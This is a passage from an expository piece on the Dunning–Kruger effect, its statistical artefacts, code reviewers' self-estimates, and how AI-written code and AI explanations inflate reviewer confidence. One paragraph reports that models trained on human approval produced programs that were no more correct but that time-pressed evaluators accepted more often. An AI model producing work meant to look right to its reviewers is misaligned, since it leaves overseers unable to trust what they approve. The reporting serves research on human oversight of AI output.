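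The example shows that the pattern can arise even if the least skilled have no special deficit in self-knowledge. It doesn't show that real people all follow the same rule. Self-estimates that rise only 2 points for every 10-point rise in actual score also still reflect poor self-knowledge.

### Hard tasks and easy ones

If the pattern comes from a shared tendency, changing that tendency should change which group seems to judge itself worst. On a task so hard that most people assume others did better, the 65 might drop to 35. The errors would then be +15, −5, −25 and −45, and the best performers would seem to judge themselves worst, because they would underestimate themselves the most.

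Burson, Larrick and Klayman found this kind of reversal in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006). Across twelve tasks, the best and worst performers judged their rank about equally well when the task was moderately difficult, but the best performers were less accurate than the worst on harder tasks. They proposed a "noise plus bias" explanation, in which people at every skill level make similarly imprecise estimates around a shared default that may be too high or too low. The dual-burden account does not easily explain this result, because it implies that skilled people should have the knowledge to judge themselves on hard tasks too. Its defenders can answer that rank also depends on how other people performed, which a skilled person may misjudge. Kruger and Dunning gave that reason for why the top quarter of their participants underestimated their rank.

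People can even misjudge their score and their rank in opposite directions. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that people doing difficult tasks tend to overestimate their scores while believing that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. A reviewer who has just worked through a set of subtle defects may therefore overestimate her catch rate and still sincerely say that her colleagues probably did better. Asking her only about her catch rate, or only about how she compares with her colleagues, would give a misleading picture of her confidence.

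In a study by McIntosh and colleagues, 151 people who solved reasoning puzzles fit the pattern described for easy tasks. On average, they placed themselves at the 58th percentile but underestimated their scores, guessing 62 when the average was 78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The largest errors in rank were overestimates by weak solvers, while the largest errors in score were underestimates by strong solvers.

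### Luck and the ends of the scale

A third source of the pattern is the way researchers usually analyse the data. Suppose 100 reviewers each catch half of all defects in the long run, and each estimates that they catch half. An experimenter tests each reviewer on ten seeded defects and sorts them by the number they caught. By luck alone, the bottom quarter will catch about 3 of the 10 and the top quarter about 7. The bottom quarter will then seem to overestimate itself by about 20 percentage points and the top quarter to underestimate itself by about 20, even though every reviewer's estimate is accurate.

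The mistake is using the same score both to decide who is unskilled and to measure how wrong they are about themselves. McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double dipping" in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a 2022 feature in The Psychologist. Bad luck on the test puts a reviewer in the bottom group and also inflates their apparent overestimate. This can be avoided by grouping people by their scores on one set of items and comparing their self-estimates with their scores on another. If the reviewers were tested again on ten new defects, both quarters would average 5 and both errors would disappear.

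That fix does not address the weak link between self-estimates and skill. The rule with 65 and 0.2 uses true percentiles, which are unaffected by luck, and still produces the whole pattern.

The ends of the scale also matter, because a reviewer who catches one defect in ten can underestimate herself by only one but overestimate herself by nine. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, tried to explain the entire pattern this way. They had 665 economics students in Moscow predict their mark on a statistics exam halfway through it, with a bonus point for anyone who came within three marks. They modelled each prediction as the true mark plus a random error, equally variable for everyone, that keeps the prediction between 0 and 100. The model produced the familiar curve, and they concluded that no psychological explanation is necessary.

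Magnus and Peresetsky's own estimates suggest that this overstates the effect of the limits. The students' errors had a standard deviation of about 13 marks, so a student heading for a mark of 25 would reach the lower limit only about once in 40 predictions. To match the observed curve closely, Magnus and Peresetsky had to raise the random error to about 30 marks, more than twice what the students showed. The limits probably contribute to the pattern among people with extreme scores, but they can't produce much of it among people with middling scores.

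### Do low scorers recognise their errors less well?

This leaves open whether unskilled people also have less insight into their own ability. If people with low IQs had less insight, their ratings of their own intelligence should scatter more widely around the general trend. Gignac and Zajenkowski tested this in 2020 and found equal scatter across the whole IQ range.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that the equal scatter probably comes from how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the ratings to IQ points. They used evenly spaced steps, but percentile ranks aren't evenly spaced in IQ. The 50th and 84th percentiles are 15 points apart, and so are the 84th and 98th. An even conversion distorts the ends of the scale, where a difference between low and high scorers would be clearest. The objection makes the finding of equal scatter hard to rely on, though it doesn't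 show that low scorers have less insight.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) took a more direct approach in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They repeated the logic and grammar studies online, each with nearly 4,000 people, of whom they analysed about 3,500. They compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their own scores.

In both models, a person starts with a belief about their ability, looks back over each answer, decides whether it was right, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior beliefs with evidence. The person misjudges each answer with probability ε. Someone who gets a share p of the answers right will therefore believe that this share is right:

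```
(1 - ε) × p + ε × (1 - p)
```

The first model gives everyone the same ε. For the grammar test, the best-fitting value was 0.4, where 0.5 would be guessing. Leaving aside prior beliefs and lucky guesses, someone who gets 20% right then believes they got 44% right, and someone who gets 80% right believes they got 56%. Their real scores differ by 60 points but their beliefs differ by only 12, which is the factor of 0.2 again. So even if everyone is equally good at spotting their own errors, weak performers overestimate themselves and strong ones underestimate themselves. An optimistic prior belief then makes the overestimates larger and the underestimates smaller.

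The second model expresses the dual burden by letting ε fall as the score rises. In the best fit for grammar, ε fell from 0.45 for someone with every answer wrong to 0.35 for someone with every answer right. By the same calculation, the two people above would now believe 46% and 58% of their answers are right, instead of 44% and 56%.

The second model fitted better in both studies, with strong statistical evidence, but it reduced the total squared error by only 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. When Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quarters, as earlier researchers had, the two models looked alike. They also inferred ε from each person's single estimate of a total score, without asking about individual answers. They acknowledge that changing how firmly people hold their prior beliefs produces similar curves.

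McIntosh and colleagues did ask about individual answers, in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. Participants attempted 48 puzzles used only to measure their skill, then 90 more, rating their confidence from 1 to 4 after each. The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and how much participants overestimated their rank.

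Weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But their metacognitive efficiency, which takes account of how much information they had to work with, was no lower. Its correlation with performance was −0.13 (margin of error −0.29 to +0.05). Efficiency is a ratio, and ratings from only 90 puzzles per person give a noisy estimate of it. Noise weakens correlations, so this result doesn't rule out a modest true relation. Still, if weaker solvers had a special deficit in judging their own answers, the correlation should be positive, and the estimate was slightly negative.

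Weak solvers were also less confident than strong ones. Their average rating was about 2.3, roughly what the best solvers gave when they were wrong. McIntosh and colleagues call this appropriate humility. That may be too generous, since a rating of 2.3 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, and people performing near chance arguably should have given lower ratings. Still, weak solvers don't look as arrogant here as the stereotype suggests.

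They also estimated how much of the link between skill and misjudgement was due to performance and how much to self-monitoring. Performance accounted for all of it, and differences in self-monitoring slightly weakened it. The performance result is unsurprising, because misjudgement is the estimate minus the performance. The self-monitoring result is more of a problem for the dual-burden account, which holds that less skilled people overestimate themselves partly because they are worse at monitoring their own performance.

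### How both results can be right

Jansen and colleagues concluded that low performers are worse at recognising their errors, while McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the dual-burden account is wrong. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. ε describes how often people misjudge their answers, so it is closer to sensitivity than to efficiency, and McIntosh and colleagues also found lower sensitivity in weak solvers. Weak solvers would have lower sensitivity even if they monitored themselves perfectly, because sensitivity rises with skill.

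Both results suggest that the difference in error recognition contributes little to the pattern. Including it improved Jansen and colleagues' model by a percent or so and didn't help at all in McIntosh and colleagues' data. Poor error recognition slightly increases low scorers' overestimates in the model but slightly reduced them in the puzzle data. This may be because the tasks differ. A question with five possible answers often includes a tempting wrong one, while a hard puzzle with two choices may leave a weak solver unsure.

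### Dunning's reply

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied to McIntosh and Della Sala's feature in The Psychologist with evidence he thought they had ignored. Feld and colleagues had avoided double dipping by sorting economics students by their grades in earlier courses, and found a somewhat smaller but still clear pattern in the students' estimates of their exam scores. The pattern had also remained after corrections for unreliable test scores. Dunning counted Jansen and colleagues' model as support for the original explanation.

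He also described a resuscitation course that 36 of 95 medical students failed. Only 3 of the 36 realised they had failed when first asked, and 17 did after watching a video of their performance. The first number is weak evidence of poor insight, because if nearly everyone expects to pass, nearly everyone who fails will be mistaken, however good their insight. The second is more informative, because the video helped many of them, yet more than half still didn't realise they had failed.

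McIntosh and Della Sala replied that they had never denied the pattern, only that it reveals a special lack of insight. They agreed that the pattern survives without double dipping, and took this to show how widely regression applies. They answered Jansen and colleagues' study by pointing to the two models that look the same when results are grouped into quarters. They also thought some of Dunning's other examples were circular. In one, a survey had found that people who endorse myths about autism know the least about it, which is unavoidable if the knowledge test includes some of the myths.

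McIntosh and Della Sala agree with Dunning that following a wrong rule can produce real overconfidence with a psychological cause. In Dunning's example, £100 invested at 5% compound interest grows to £265 over 20 years. Someone who adds £5 a year gets £200 and feels sure of it, while someone with no method knows they are guessing. The Wason puzzles are probably another case, since students who solved almost none of them believed they had solved more than half.

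A reviewer who reads `if x != y` as "skip comparing a number with itself" is applying a definite, familiar and wrong rule, and may well be more confident than one who doesn't understand the line. A study made up mostly of defects that reviewers misread in this way would find more real overconfidence than one in which reviewers are merely unsure.

### Good learners who monitor poorly

More recent work shows that this pattern reveals little about people's insight into their own performance. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined 43 results covering 2,406 people who memorised items and predicted, one by one, which they would recall later. Those who recalled more were slightly worse at predicting which items they would recall, with a correlation of −0.10. In a preregistered experiment with 481 people learning Swahili words, the correlation was −0.27. The main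 reason seems to be that good learners remembered many words they had expected to forget.

The same experiment produced a textbook Dunning–Kruger pattern. The weakest quarter of learners overestimated their recall by 32 percentage points, and the strongest quarter underestimated theirs by 13. Yet the weak learners' item-by-item predictions were more informative than the strong learners', so anyone who saw only those two figures would wrongly conclude that the weak learners had less insight.

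These results don't show that good code reviewers are poor at judging their own performance, because the participants were predicting their future memory, whereas a reviewer judges a verdict already given. Hu and colleagues also left out tests in which people choose between answers, because lucky guesses make poor performers seem worse at judging themselves than they are. A reviewer who must call code sound or defective is taking that kind of test, so if a study finds that strong and weak reviewers differ in insight, part of the difference could come from guessing.

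### What to do about a weak reviewer's overestimate

A reviewer who catches 40% of defects but believes she catches 75% will skip tests she should run, and her faulty approvals do the same damage whatever the cause of her belief. As Dunning says of medical students who expect a B− and get a D+ or lower, the misjudgement is real even if statistics explain it. A team therefore has good reason to worry about its weakest reviewers' self-estimates, but the pattern may not hold in every setting. Fernandes and colleagues found that the least skilled were no longer the most overconfident when people solved problems with ChatGPT's help.

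The best remedy depends on the cause. If the reviewer is as optimistic as everyone else and just as poor at judging where she stands, she needs to know her actual catch rate. So do her stronger colleagues, whose estimates are no better informed. If she misses defects because she misunderstands what a piece of code does, correcting that should help her catch more of them and recognise those she missed before, as the training did for the logic students. Training in self-monitoring makes most sense if she makes poor use of evidence she already has. Her large overestimate doesn't show that she does, and a low efficiency score would be better evidence.

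Regression can also make a useless remedy look successful. Suppose a manager tests the 100 reviewers who each catch half of all defects, sends the bottom quarter to a workshop on self-awareness, and tests them again on ten new defects. Their average overestimate will fall from about 20 points to about zero, even if the workshop has no effect.

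## When code reviewers' self-estimates match the defects they find

Most participants in the last section's experiments were answering test questions. Code reviewers have an advantage because they can judge their performance from the list of defects they found. In the 1980s and 1990s, two groups of researchers asked professional programmers to search a program for defects and then estimate what share they had found. Both groups reported encouraging results, but both results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem.

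### Higher estimates from people who found more

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared three ways of finding defects. The participants included 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors, who each worked on three short programs, using a different method for each.

Code readers had the program and its specification. They worked out what each small part of the code did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. Functional testers had the specification and could run the program but couldn't see the code. Structural testers wrote tests to run every statement in the code, and only then received the specification and checked the output against it.

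After each session, the professionals estimated the percentage of defects they had found. Their estimates had an overall correlation of 0.57 with the true percentages. The correlation was 0.79 for code readers and 0.57 for structural testers, but functional testers' estimates had no detectable relation to their results. This makes sense because the two groups of testers ran tests that exposed only 62% of the defects on average. An unexposed defect leaves the output looking normal, so a functional tester has little basis for guessing how many such defects remain.

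A correlation of 0.57 is high for self-assessment, but on average the professionals still thought they had found 75% of the defects when they had found 50%. Given the averages and spreads that Basili and Selby report, someone who found 30% would typically have claimed about 65%, and someone who found 80% would have claimed about 90%. The estimates rose with performance but were too high at almost every level of performance. Code readers may have been less overconfident than the others, since they found about 60% of the defects, but Basili and Selby give the average estimate only for all three methods together.

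The correlation may also reflect differences in difficulty between the programs more than the professionals' knowledge of their own skill. They found about 75% of the defects in a set of list-handling routines, 47% in a text formatter and 28% in a database program. If each of them had given these averages as their estimates, with no idea of their own skill, the estimates would have had a correlation of about 0.69 with the true percentages, which is higher than the one they achieved. The code readers' correlation of 0.79 comes from the same mixture of easy and hard programs. Noticing that a program is hard helps a team decide which code needs a second look, but it doesn't help them decide whose reviews to trust.

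### A median error of zero

El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, wanted to know whether such estimates were good enough to act on. Their question concerned inspections, which are formal code reviews, and the decision whether to inspect the same code again for defects that the first inspection missed. An inspector who has found 15 defects and thinks that they are 75% of the total has implicitly estimated the total:

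```
estimated total     = defects found / estimated share found
                    = 15 / 0.75 = 20
estimated remaining = 20 - 15   = 5
```

A team can then limit how many defects may remain, or set a minimum share that inspectors must find. If the minimum is 80%, the code needs a second inspection, because this inspector found an estimated 75%. If a colleague has found 3 defects that she missed, the pair have found 18 of an estimated 20, or 90%, and the code passes.

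El Emam and colleagues tried this with 30 developers at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telecommunications equipment. Each developer inspected one module from the company's own software, between 375 and 666 lines long and with 8 to 11 known defects. The developers used a one-page checklist of 27 questions, wrote down every defect they found, and then estimated what percentage of the defects they had found. The researchers calculated the total number of defects that each estimate implied and compared it with the true total. The median error was zero, so the developers as a group showed no tendency to overestimate or underestimate themselves.

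A median of zero doesn't mean that individual developers knew how well they had done, because the errors could also have balanced out if everyone had given the same middling estimate, as with Dora and her colleagues. A correlation between estimated and actual shares would help distinguish these cases, but El Emam and colleagues don't report one.

The middle half of the errors ran from −25% to +21%, where a negative error means that the developer thought there were fewer defects than there really were. The other half of the developers were at least that far off. For a developer who had found 60% of the defects, an error of −25% means claiming 80%, and an error of +21% means claiming about 50%. The first is an overestimate of 20 percentage points and the second an underestimate of only about 10, although the two errors are similar in size. Measuring the error in the total number of defects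 implied by a developer's claim therefore makes overconfidence look small. Even if this developer had claimed to have found everything, the error would have been only −40%.

Developers rated their experience with the C programming language and with the type of software, and neither rating correlated significantly with the error in their estimates. This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference, since there were only 30 developers and most considered themselves experienced. El Emam and colleagues also seem to have kept the plus or minus signs on the errors, so their analysis could have missed a tendency for experienced developers to make smaller errors in both directions.

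Bosch almost never inspected code twice. Using the estimates to decide when to reinspect worked about as well as this practice when the required standard was low, and much better when it was high. But most code needs a second inspection when the standard is high, so always reinspecting would also have beaten Bosch's practice, without any estimates. El Emam and colleagues did not compare the estimates with that rule or include the cost of unnecessary inspections.

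Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, cite the median of zero but warn that relying entirely on such estimates makes decisions less transparent. They evaluate an alternative that infers the number of missed defects from the overlap between several inspectors' lists but tends to underestimate it with fewer than four inspectors.

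### Why the Bosch developers were not overconfident on average

The Bosch result still needs explaining, because the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment overestimated themselves by 25 percentage points. The Bosch developers may have estimated more accurately because they followed a checklist, kept a written log, made their estimates after the work, and answered a question about something countable. All 30 worked under the same conditions, so the study can't show which of these mattered, if any did.

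*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses comparing people's views of their own ability with their measured performance. The average correlation was 0.29. The paper also compared results across different kinds of question and task.

| Comparison | Correlations | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Specific question or general one | 0.28 or 0.18 | 7 |
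| Estimate after the task or before it | 0.29 or 0.27 | 4 |
| Objective scoring or subjective scoring | 0.30 or 0.22 | 4 of each |
| Simple task or highly complex one | 0.32 or 0.20 | 2 |
| Familiar task or unfamiliar one | 0.32 or 0.26 | 2 |

Zell and Krizan did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. They also point out that a correlation can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. Their results are therefore relevant to whether better reviewers give higher estimates, but only indirectly to why the Bosch developers weren't too optimistic on average.

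The case for a countable question is the strongest of the four. "What percentage of the defects in this module did you find?" is much more specific than "How good are you at reviewing code?", and it has an objective answer. Krizan told Iowa State University (2014) that specific criteria help because they limit how people can interpret an ability. A reviewer asked whether she is good at her job can think of her speed or her tactful comments, but she has less room to do that when asked about defects in one module. But Basili and Selby asked almost the same question and got estimates that were far too high, so a specific question isn't enough.

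Asking people to estimate their performance after the work rather than before seems to matter less than one would expect. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing opinions of themselves affect how a task feels to them, so someone who thinks highly of their ability finds the same test easier and learns little from taking it. However, another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found that the correlation between estimated and actual performance depended on when people made their estimates. There is also a reason to ask code reviewers in particular afterwards, because the share of defects that Basili and Selby's professionals found varied greatly from program to program, and nobody can account for a program's difficulty before reading it.

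To estimate what share of the defects she found, a reviewer can count the ones in her log, but she still has to guess how many there were. Her count will also be too high if it includes false alarms. Suppose a module has 10 defects and she logs 8, but 3 of those are false alarms. Even if she guesses the total correctly, she will claim to have found 80% of the defects when she found 50%. El Emam and colleagues recognised this danger, but their developers raised very few false alarms.

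The Bosch developers may also have been unusually good at guessing the total, because they were inspecting their own company's code and probably knew roughly how many defects to expect. The developer who underestimated their own performance by far the most usually worked on a different platform, which El Emam and colleagues think explains the error. If familiarity helped, the result may not apply to reviewers of AI-generated code, who may have little idea how many defects a new model tends to leave.

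El Emam and colleagues expected systematic reading to make estimates more precise. A checklist divides a complex job into simpler ones, and Zell and Krizan found that people judge their own ability more accurately on simple tasks. The checklist also reminds reviewers what they haven't yet looked for. But someone who has answered all 27 questions may feel thorough and forget that the list doesn't cover every kind of defect.

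Basili and Selby's code readers, who gave the best estimates, used a systematic method that resembles self-explanation, because they had to work out for themselves what each part of the program did. But Basili and Selby compared them with people who ran tests, not with people who read code in the ordinary way, so their advantage could have come simply from studying the code and the specification together.

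A fifth possibility is that the developers had no reason to exaggerate. Their estimates were part of a training session, and no release depended on them. El Emam and colleagues warn that a team behind schedule might be tempted to inflate its estimates so that code can pass. They suggest holding people accountable for their estimates, citing a study in which accountability was associated with more accurate estimates of software costs.

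### Feedback

In Zell and Krizan's synthesis, the correlation between self-estimates and performance was 0.63 for skill in a language but only 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying. This was the widest gap in the synthesis. Zell and Krizan think feedback explains much of it. Language learners constantly find out whether they have understood or used a word correctly, while people who believe they have spotted a lie seldom learn whether they were right. This explanation is plausible, but each figure comes from a single meta-analysis, and language tests also have clearer right answers, which could account for some of the gap.

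Code reviewers get feedback mainly on the defects they catch. The code's author usually confirms or disputes a reported defect within days, but a reviewer who misses one may not hear about it for months, if ever, and someone else may be fixing it by then. She could easily remember many successes without knowing how many defects she missed.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested a more complete kind of feedback in *Knowing About Knowing*. Their 249 online participants answered two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was wrong on two questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

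Between the two sets, everyone answered four more questions. For half of the participants, these were a tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained the participant's mistakes. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four, so the tutorial showed the AI's errors as well as the participant's. Separately, half of the participants saw highlights throughout the experiment, meant to explain the AI's advice by marking the phrases that had most influenced it.

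Among those who received the tutorial, 87 had misjudged their score on the first set, by an average of 1.67 questions out of six. On the second set, their average error fell to 1.14. Both those who had overestimated their score and those who had underestimated it became more accurate. The highlighted phrases made no detectable difference. Supplied explanations could still help self-assessment, because the tutorial contained them too. Its explanations told people what was wrong with their own answers, while the highlights left them to work out how the marked phrases supported the AI's answers.

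However, the tutorial may have contributed little to the improvement. He and colleagues selected people who had misjudged their first score and didn't compare them with similar people who had received no tutorial, so regression to the mean could explain much of the change. Suppose every participant has a 57% chance of getting each question right, which was the average in the experiment, and always guesses a score of 3 out of 6. Those who are wrong about their score on the first set will be wrong by an average of 1.41 questions. On the second set, the same people will be wrong by an average of 0.99, even though they have learned nothing. Their average error falls by 0.42, compared with the fall of 0.53 that He and colleagues observed.

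The tutorial also appeared to do harm. People who had underestimated themselves got 73% of the first set right but only 55% of the second. Those who had overestimated themselves went from 46% to 51%, which was not a significant improvement. He et al. suggest that the underestimators learned they were better than they had thought and began to consider themselves better than the AI, or that they lost trust in the AI after seeing it make mistakes.

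Neither explanation fits all of the results. People who trusted themselves more, or the AI less, should have become better at keeping a correct answer when the AI advised a wrong one. Instead, the proportion who did so fell from 72% to 30%. Luck is a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline. People who underestimate their score are more likely than others to have done well by chance, and this group's second score was close to the average for the whole experiment. He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on the second set between everyone who had received the tutorial and everyone who hadn't.

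Even so, a lesson designed to humble overconfident reviewers could do harm, because it will also reach those who already doubt themselves too much. He and colleagues recommend that tutorials show people their strengths as well as their weaknesses. Feedback seemed to cause a similar problem for the medical residents described earlier, making them less confident mainly about the diagnoses they had got right.

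Telling a reviewer her own catch rate is more direct than teaching her a general lesson about error, and it avoids that problem because a reviewer who has been underestimating herself learns that she catches more than she thought. A team can do this by seeding defects in code and then showing her which ones she missed. Ten seeded defects give too rough an estimate, so the team needs to combine results from several sessions. Even with forty defects, the measured rate for someone whose true catch rate is 50% will typically be off by about 8 percentage points.

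A team can also correct its reviewers' estimates without making the reviewers any better at judging themselves. In Basili and Selby's data, people who claimed to have found 75% of the defects had found about 50% on average, and people who claimed 100% had found about two thirds. A team with similar records of its own could adjust each new estimate the same way. For either method, the seeded code has to resemble the code the reviewers normally see. A catch rate measured on Basili and Selby's list-handling routines would have been a very poor guide to how many defects the same people would miss in the database program.

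## How AI authorship changes reviewers' confidence

The professionals at NASA and Bosch reviewed code that people had written. A reviewer often knows how careful a colleague is, and clumsy names or a muddled structure can show where the author struggled. AI-written code often looks equally tidy whether it is right or wrong, so the reviewer has to base her confidence on something other than these cues.

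People can't compare a verdict with the truth while they are still forming it. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Knowing (Not) to Know* that people instead rely on cues, such as how easily something reads or how familiar it seems. A reviewer's cues might include polished code, a sensible comment, a quick decision, trust in the tool, or a feeling that she could have written the code herself. A cue helps her judge her verdicts only if it differs between right and wrong verdicts.

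### Knowing that an AI wrote the code

Reviewers say AI authorship makes them warier. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and by AI. About 65% said they began with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. The share who would block a change they were still unsure about was 19% for human-written changes and 44% for AI-written ones.

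For AI-written changes, 55% of the reviewers counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for changes written by people. They also relied less on test coverage when reviewing AI-written changes. Many of these reviewers therefore respond to their doubts about AI by relying more on their own judgment, which makes overestimating that judgment more dangerous.

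Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated for some participants and left unlabelled for others. Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length as they did across unlabelled code, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers didn't score who found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

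Rahman and colleagues describe two experiments that did measure results. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision to some code, and found no detectable effect of labelling it as written by a person or an AI. But more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. In a smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues, 28 participants repaired AI-generated code, and those who knew its source checked it more and did better in some respects. Knowing that an AI wrote the code may therefore prompt some extra checking, but a reviewer can't use that knowledge to identify which of her approvals are wrong, because the label is the same on all of them.

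### Code that looks right

Practitioners complain that polished code hides defects. One comment collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reads, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones."

Two early experiments suggested that AI could make people more confident without making the code better. In 2023, Perry and colleagues gave some of their 47 participants an AI assistant for security-related programming tasks. According to Rahman and colleagues, those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. A year later, Wen and colleagues trained language models by rewarding them for answers that human evaluators would approve. The models' programs became no more correct, but evaluators working under time limits accepted wrong programs about 18 percentage points more often. Both experiments used models far weaker than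 today's, and Perry and colleagues' participants were writing code rather than reviewing it. Training on human approval could still have the effect that Wen and colleagues found, and developers continue to train models partly this way.

Kaufman and Murali have since measured reviewers' accuracy and confidence together. They paired each of 26 short functions from a standard set of programming problems with one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each of the 86 participants, about two thirds of them professional developers, received ten of these pairs. Participants had to assume that the function was right and decide whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly.

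They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives the d′ and criterion mentioned earlier:

```
catch rate       = 0.490
false-alarm rate = 1 - 0.739 = 0.261

d′ = z(0.490) - z(0.261) = -0.025 + 0.640  ≈  0.62
c  = -½ [z(0.490) + z(0.261)]              ≈ +0.33
```

The positive criterion shows that participants leaned towards accepting assertions. Without that lean, a reviewer with the same d′ would catch about 62% of the incorrect assertions but would also reject 38% of the correct ones. The lean therefore explains some of the missed errors, but the main problem is that participants could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. About half the assertions were wrong. Participants may have been following a habit from work in which defects are rarer, since accepting most assertions is sensible when most are correct.

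The totals also hide large differences between functions. The function `common` returns the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. Its incorrect assertion keeps repeats from the first list when it builds the expected answer. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the assertion expects two and raises an error. Only 10% of participants recognised this assertion as incorrect, while 92% recognised the correct one for the same function. For `match_parens`, a function about matching brackets, 82% recognised the incorrect assertion but only 18% recognised the correct one. Some correct code looked wrong to participants, so they weren't simply believing whatever the model had written.

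Kaufman and Murali compared participants' confidence in right and wrong verdicts on both correct and incorrect assertions. Average confidence for all four combinations was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, with no significant difference. Participants who approved an incorrect assertion felt about as sure as those who approved a correct one.

That is weak evidence of a failure of self-monitoring, because d′ was only 0.62. A reviewer with the same d′ and criterion who monitored themselves perfectly and stated honest probabilities would average only 3 or 4 percentage points more confidence on right verdicts than on wrong ones, a difference that would be hard to detect on a scale from 0 to 5. The level of confidence is more suspicious. The perfect self-monitor would average 61%, and a rating of 4 out of 5 sounds higher, though we can't tell by how much because the scale isn't a probability.

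Participants had about twice the odds of judging an assertion correctly when it contained a type check (for example, that the result is an integer) or tested whether two quantities were equal. Interviews with ten more programmers suggest this is because each clause in these assertions usually matched part of the function's description, so the programmers could check the clauses one by one. A reviewer who can't do this has a more specific reason to lower her confidence than a general sense that the code is difficult. However, Kaufman and Murali found these differences by exploring the data and didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

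Experience isn't a safe reason for a reviewer to be more confident either. Accuracy had no detectable relation to programming experience, skill in Python, practice at writing assertions or use of language models. Each person made at most ten judgments, so the measure of individual accuracy is noisy, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for experts. But it showed no sign of an advantage large enough to justify much extra confidence.

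The experiment has other limits. The mistakes that current models still make might be harder to spot than the ones in the experiment. Real reviewers see whole changes, often with tests, instead of single assertions. And because the experiment had no assertions written by people, it can't show that programmers are worse at judging AI's work than a colleague's.

### Quick decisions and gut feelings

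Kaufman and Murali also recorded how long each judgment took. When an assertion was incorrect, people who rejected it took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. This difference alone doesn't show that a reviewer should distrust her fast verdicts, because she knows only her verdict and how long it took, not whether the assertion is correct. The times look different when grouped by verdict.

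| Verdict | Average time when right | Average time when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the assertion | 103 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Rejected the assertion | 123 seconds | 108 seconds |

Correct and incorrect approvals differ by only 6 seconds in review time, so speed is a poor guide to which approvals need another look, at least in judgments this short. Speed is slightly more useful for judging rejections, but those matter less because someone will probably examine the rejected code again.

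Relying on intuition was a better warning sign in the interviews. The ten programmers talked through five assertions each, and the researchers noted when someone judged an assertion by feel instead of working through it. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 verdicts, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may have misled people, or they may have fallen back on it when an assertion was too hard to work through. Either way, a reviewer who notices that she is approving something because it "sounds correct" has a good reason to test it. The numbers are small, though, and Kaufman and Murali had chosen three of the five functions because people judged one of each function's two assertions much more accurately than the other.

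### Comments and explanations from the AI

A clear comment from the AI can make a reviewer feel that she understands the code. Kaufman and Murali tested four kinds of comments. Exact comments matched the assertion, over-specified ones added a condition, under-specified ones left a condition out, and incorrect ones did both. For the function `common`, the under-specified comment described the returned elements as sorted and present in both lists, but left out that each could appear only once.

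Under-specified comments had the most worrying effect. Participants who saw one rated their confidence at 4.25 on average, compared with 3.99 for those who saw no comment. Their accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without a comment, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants who saw an exact comment had noticeably better odds of being right than those who saw an under-specified one, and that difference was reliable. The experiment therefore shows that under-specified comments raise confidence, but it doesn't firmly establish that reviewers would judge better if someone deleted them.

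Even exact comments didn't improve accuracy significantly more than no comments did. Participants spent longer on assertions with comments, an average of 105 to 115 seconds versus 94 without. A reviewer could easily mistake the added reading time for more careful checking.

The length of an explanation can have a similar effect outside programming. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

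Explanations also affect people who use AI as a second reviewer. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants saw nine proposed changes to open-source code, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. The recommendation came alone, with the AI's reasons, or with reasons and detailed notes on particular lines.

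| What participants saw | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Decisions that matched the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
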